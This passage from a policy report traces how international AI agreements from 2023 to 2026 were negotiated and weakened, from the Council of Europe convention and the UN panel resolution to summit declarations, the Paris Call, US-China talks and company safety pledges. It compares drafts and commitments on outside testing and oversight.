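Several of the Assembly's 11 amendments would have restored language from earlier drafts. None of the 11 appears in the adopted articles, which can be compared with the committee's last version, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ambassadors acting for the ministers had the text on their agenda only 12 days after the Assembly voted. Any substantial change would also have reopened negotiations with countries that had no seat in the Assembly or on the Committee of Ministers.

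One late change, which the Assembly had not asked for, made the text slightly stricter. The committee's version said that risk management measures "should" include monitoring and documentation, among other things. The adopted text drops the word, so the "shall" earlier in the sentence applies to these items. The lawyers may only have been tidying the wording.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

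Defenders of the compromise argue that only European countries would have joined a stricter convention. EU countries were already going to be bound by the AI Act, so a treaty that only they joined would have added little. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee, argued that a binding text could still leave countries room to adapt its duties to their own legal systems. Parties may also protect people more than the convention requires, and they can add to the convention later. The Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime, which also relies on general principles, has attracted countries far outside Europe.

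The compromise worked fairly well, judged by signatures. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories in October 2026: the EU, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five of the 11 non-member states that took part in the talks (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). All four governments that had pressed for the opt-in signed.

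However, signing the convention does not bind a country to carry it out, and only the EU has ratified it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026.

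The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The first draft required six, including four from members. Because the EU is not a member, at least four more ratifications are needed even under the lower threshold. In December 2026, two and a half years after its adoption, the convention is still not in force, whereas the tobacco treaty entered into force less than two years after its adoption.

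Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the convention under President Trump. If it doesn't, the main concession to the United States will have secured little more from it than a signature, much as concessions in the tobacco talks failed to get the country to join that treaty. But negotiators made the concession in March 2024, eight months before the presidential election, so this outcome wouldn't show that it was a mistake at the time. The concession also made the convention easier to accept for Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which could still ratify.

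Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies.

| Signatory | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Norway | Will apply the main duties to companies |
| EU | Will apply the main duties to companies through the AI Act |
| Ukraine | Will take "other appropriate measures" |

The other 18 do not have to make their declarations until they ratify. None of the countries that asked for the opt-in has made a declaration yet, and what they declare will be the most important test of it. An opt-out would probably have made no difference to Norway or the EU, but Ukraine could have used one to exempt its companies.

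The EU's declaration is weaker than it looks because it depends on the AI Act, which the EU can amend. Eight days before the EU ratified the convention, negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

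## Agreements among governments on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

The Council of Europe's AI convention will bind the countries that ratify it. Most other agreements among governments on the most capable AI are non-binding declarations. Governments have published few of the drafts, so it is usually hard to tell whether somebody weakened the text or nobody proposed anything stronger. The main exception is a United Nations resolution of August 2025, which created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI and whose drafts are public.

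### The UN resolution, draft by draft

In September 2024, governments had agreed to create the two bodies as part of a UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how the bodies would work. They issued a first version, the "zero draft", on 19 March 2025 and four revisions between May and July, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

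The March column in the table comes from a response by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, which quotes the zero draft's operative paragraphs one by one (ICC, 2025). The June column comes from the second revision, United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and the last column comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

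| Subject | March 2025 | Early June 2025 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's task | Scientific assessments, "including by undertaking analysis" | A "non-prescriptive" summary of existing research | Same as June |
| Panel's members | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General, 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | 40 members, appointed by the Assembly from the Secretary-General's list | Same as June, with a limit per nationality |
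| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure required | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required, also after appointment |
| Outside experts | May take part in working groups | Not mentioned | May be consulted "informally" |
| Military AI | Not mentioned in the operative paragraphs | Preamble describes the Compact as non-military | Excluded |
| Staff | A secretariat | Support from existing resources | Support from existing resources |

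The panel's task became narrower. The March wording might have allowed it to do its own research. ICC asked for a clear statement that it would not, and the adopted mandate covers only "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The adopted text also omits a reference to "model biases" that ICC had questioned. Governments may have wanted these changes anyway, to avoid cost and duplication, and they did not accept all of ICC's requests. ICC also wanted the resolution to mention intellectual property and the work of the OECD, but the adopted text mentions neither.

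Because the annual report has to be non-prescriptive, the panel could find that developers' own tests miss dangerous capabilities, but it could not recommend that governments require outside testing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's panel of climate scientists, has long worked under a similar rule. Despite this rule, the AI panel warned bluntly in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to the United Nations.

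Revisions to the draft resolution both strengthened and weakened the panel's independence. Under the original draft, the Secretary-General alone would have chosen the 20 experts in charge of the work. The first revision had an Independent Appointment Committee choose the members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Half of the committee would have been government nominees elected by a new body of the Assembly, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. The second revision dropped the committee and gave the Assembly the final say on members. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the digital rights group Global Partners Digital called the second revision a "clear regression", partly for this reason.

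The second revision also weakened the duty to disclose conflicts of interest to an encouragement, but the United Nations' third revision restored the duty less than three weeks later. The adopted text adds that no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries. This makes it harder for one country or company to dominate the panel, though it also rules out some well-qualified people. The selection seems to have been fairly open. According to a UN press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call and an independent review.

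In excluding military AI, the negotiators were mostly spelling out a limit that governments had accepted the year before, since the second revision describes the Compact itself as limited to the non-military domain. The exclusion was therefore a smaller cut in scope than it appears, although its wording got firmer with each revision. Global Partners Digital objected that the limit could exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. For example, the panel could study how well a model finds flaws in hospital software, but not what an army does with the same model. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a similar point in July 2026, saying that AI "does not respect that line" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

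The resolution looks weaker when compared with earlier proposals. In 2024 a group of experts advising Guterres also proposed a standards exchange, a global data framework and a small UN office for AI, and he supported all three in remarks published by the United Nations. The resolution creates none of them. The 2025 drafts don't show why, because the negotiators started from the Compact and its two bodies.

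### What governments would have to agree later

The drafts changed most on what should follow the dialogues.

| Version | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | A summary by the dialogue's chairs |
| First revision, May | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, early June | A chapter in a later review of the Compact |
| Third revision, late June | A separate resolution on AI governance |
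| Fourth revision, July | A declaration negotiated by governments and open to endorsement by others |
| Adopted text, August | Consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" |

The adopted version is stronger than the zero draft, which didn't call for governments to agree on anything after a dialogue. It is weaker than the first, third and fourth revisions, because a "common understanding" doesn't have to be a formal document.

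Part of the weakening came very late. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two ambassadors leading the talks, sent out the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. The text that the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later is different, so at least one government probably objected. In the adopted text, consultations replaced the declaration. The adopted text also required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, a phrase that was not in the fourth revision.

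The drafts don't show who asked for these changes. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, may have. Global Partners Digital reported in June that the bloc could not support the draft and wanted a stronger role for governments and more help for poorer countries. The third revision then added passages on access to computing power and on training, and the final text restored the government nominations. This sequence fits the theory of consensus bargaining, but the passages on helping poorer countries added to the resolution instead of weakening it.

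Not all outside groups favored a stronger outcome either. ICC wanted the dialogue to produce nothing binding, so that participants could exchange experience without negotiating over wording. Global Partners Digital opposed "purely state negotiated outcomes" because they would leave out everyone except governments. Both could therefore see some advantage in dropping the declaration, although the fourth revision would have let outside groups endorse it. The adopted text only requires the chairs to take those groups' contributions into account.

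### The first dialogue

The first full dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten months later than the zero draft had planned. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. By that measure the dialogue did what its supporters wanted, since richer countries had dominated most earlier talks.

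Participants did not agree on what the dialogue was for. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it began. Governments were the only group that put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire. EJIL: Talk! also found a split over human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly in their statements, but Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not. EJIL: Talk! argued that access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments.

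Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and urged governments and companies to act on child safety without waiting for it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Stokel-Walker also describes a new UN-backed commission on AI that includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. The commission is separate from the dialogue and has no power to regulate, but it gives those companies a regular channel to heads of state that campaigners lack.

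The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its chairs have to organise the consultations on common understandings. After Geneva, governments look more likely to agree on access than on limits for the most capable models.

### The call for a global framework

Guterres asked for something more ambitious on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit he hosted in Barbados with Prime Minister Mia Mottley. He called on governments "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

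At the closing press conference he presented a milder version, a joint call for governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework. A government could do that by attending one meeting. The organisers had not planned to negotiate a text, however, so this was not dilution. Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had also lowered expectations by saying that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

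Guterres can only propose measures for member states to decide on, and his term ends this month, so somebody else will have to defend the proposal. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also notes that the summit's final declaration named no donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion to help countries build AI capacity. The summit concentrated on that kind of help. In Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the final call to action is a request for more investment in poorer countries, while the proposals on frontier models are attributed to Guterres or participants.

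The proposal may still be useful as a baseline. If governments adopt a framework in 2027, anyone will be able to check whether it still includes independent evaluation.

### Four summit declarations

Outside the UN, governments have issued declarations at four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park (England), Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley entries come from Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, and the number of Paris signers comes from the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The Seoul row describes the ministers' statement.

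| Summit | Signers | Risk thresholds | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None | Develop evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Cooperate on evaluations |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61, including China, without the United States and the United Kingdom | None | Only general aims, such as safe and trustworthy AI |
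| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None | Voluntary measures |

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a model would need stronger safeguards or should not be released. For example, a government could set one at the point where a model would give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The ministers in Seoul came closest to setting thresholds, but they only agreed to work on them. At the same summit, 16 companies went further by promising to define their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

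The declarations after Seoul were weaker on safety, and governments may have lost interest in it. But these were separate agreements, not weakened versions of a proposed text, and nobody submitted the Seoul statement for adoption in Paris. The British hosts called their meeting a "safety" summit, the French an "action" summit and the Indians an "impact" summit, and each invited a different and mostly larger group of countries, so a government could sign all four declarations without changing its views.

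The thresholds are a partial exception, because the Seoul ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Governments can fairly be criticized for not following up on that ambition, but this doesn't show that somebody removed thresholds from a draft of the statement.

The United States and the United Kingdom appear to have declined to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons, so a missing signature is not reliable evidence that a text was too strict. In Paris, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, criticised excessive regulation, which suggests that the United States found the statement too strict. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A stronger text might have won over the United Kingdom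 and pushed the United States further away.

The New Delhi declaration has the widest support of the four, and it relies on voluntary initiatives. This is consistent with the argument by the tobacco treaty's defenders that undemanding texts attract more countries, but four declarations are too few to test it. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, which had more specific language on testing, although it had far fewer signatories than New Delhi.

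### The Paris Call of November 2026

French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together again on 9 November 2026, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is more specific than the 2025 Paris statement. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the main commitments:

- Developers will publish what their models can do and the known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down.
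- Governments, developers and researchers will work out a common framework for evaluations, and the signers will collect the non-sensitive results in a public repository.
- Signers will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including a possible loss of control over a model.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

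The Paris Call's commitment to outside testing applies only "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), so developers can argue that they don't need it. No published draft shows whether the phrase was a late concession to a company or a government or was in the French draft from the start, so dilution is at most a suspicion here. The Call also has no common risk limits, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

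Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed at first. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. By 23 November, the signers included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count. According to Global Issues, 32 states and the European Commission supported a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

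The missing governments matter more than the number of signers suggests, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Another 20 signatures from countries without such companies would add diplomatic weight but would not subject any more frontier models to outside testing. As a way around this, Macron argued in his message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. A country that adopted this rule would make the voluntary text mandatory for companies that wanted to sell there.

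### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that had stayed out of the Paris Call, discussed AI in Shenzhen that same month. Afterwards US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention the military, as Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

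The difference has at least two possible explanations. The leaders may have agreed on the point but preferred not to put it in writing, because critics at home and rival governments could hold them to a written promise. Or Bessent may have described a general remark as a firmer agreement than it was. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which happened, and neither can a military officer who has to decide whether a planned system breaks the agreement. Even "involved" could mean several things. A person might choose every target, or might only approve a list of targets that software has produced.

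The United States and China put a similar but narrower position in writing in November 2024. After a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, the White House and the Chinese government both stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but the evidence that it exists is weaker than the evidence for the 2024 position, whose wording is public.

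An oral agreement on military AI would still fill a gap, since both the UN dialogue and the Barbados summit left the subject out. Separate UN talks in Geneva cover autonomous weapons. Governments extended those talks until 2028 shortly before the Barbados summit, according to Berliner Zeitung.

### Two company pledges

Companies have also made promises at the invitation of governments and, in one case, a king. Neither set came with published drafts, but one is easier to check than the other.

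On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, third-party evaluation, and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the agreement with the EU's power to fine the same companies.

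Google and Meta signed this commitment six weeks before staying out of the Paris Call, so they can't have objected to all outside evaluation. They may have disliked the French version or wanted to avoid an international process that their own government had not joined.

The White House commitment became more demanding after the companies signed it. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. Companies must have safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are not known.

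The Dumfries House Principles, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted in December 2026, are much more general. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted them. The ten principles include human control, fairness, prudence and a promise that models will be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The king mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the talks, so the companies or other participants may well have changed the wording, but there is no public record of any changes.

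LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Their vagueness may be a bigger problem. If a company has no outside evaluator by the end of December, the task force can see that it has missed the White House deadline, but it would be much harder to prove that the company had been imprudent.
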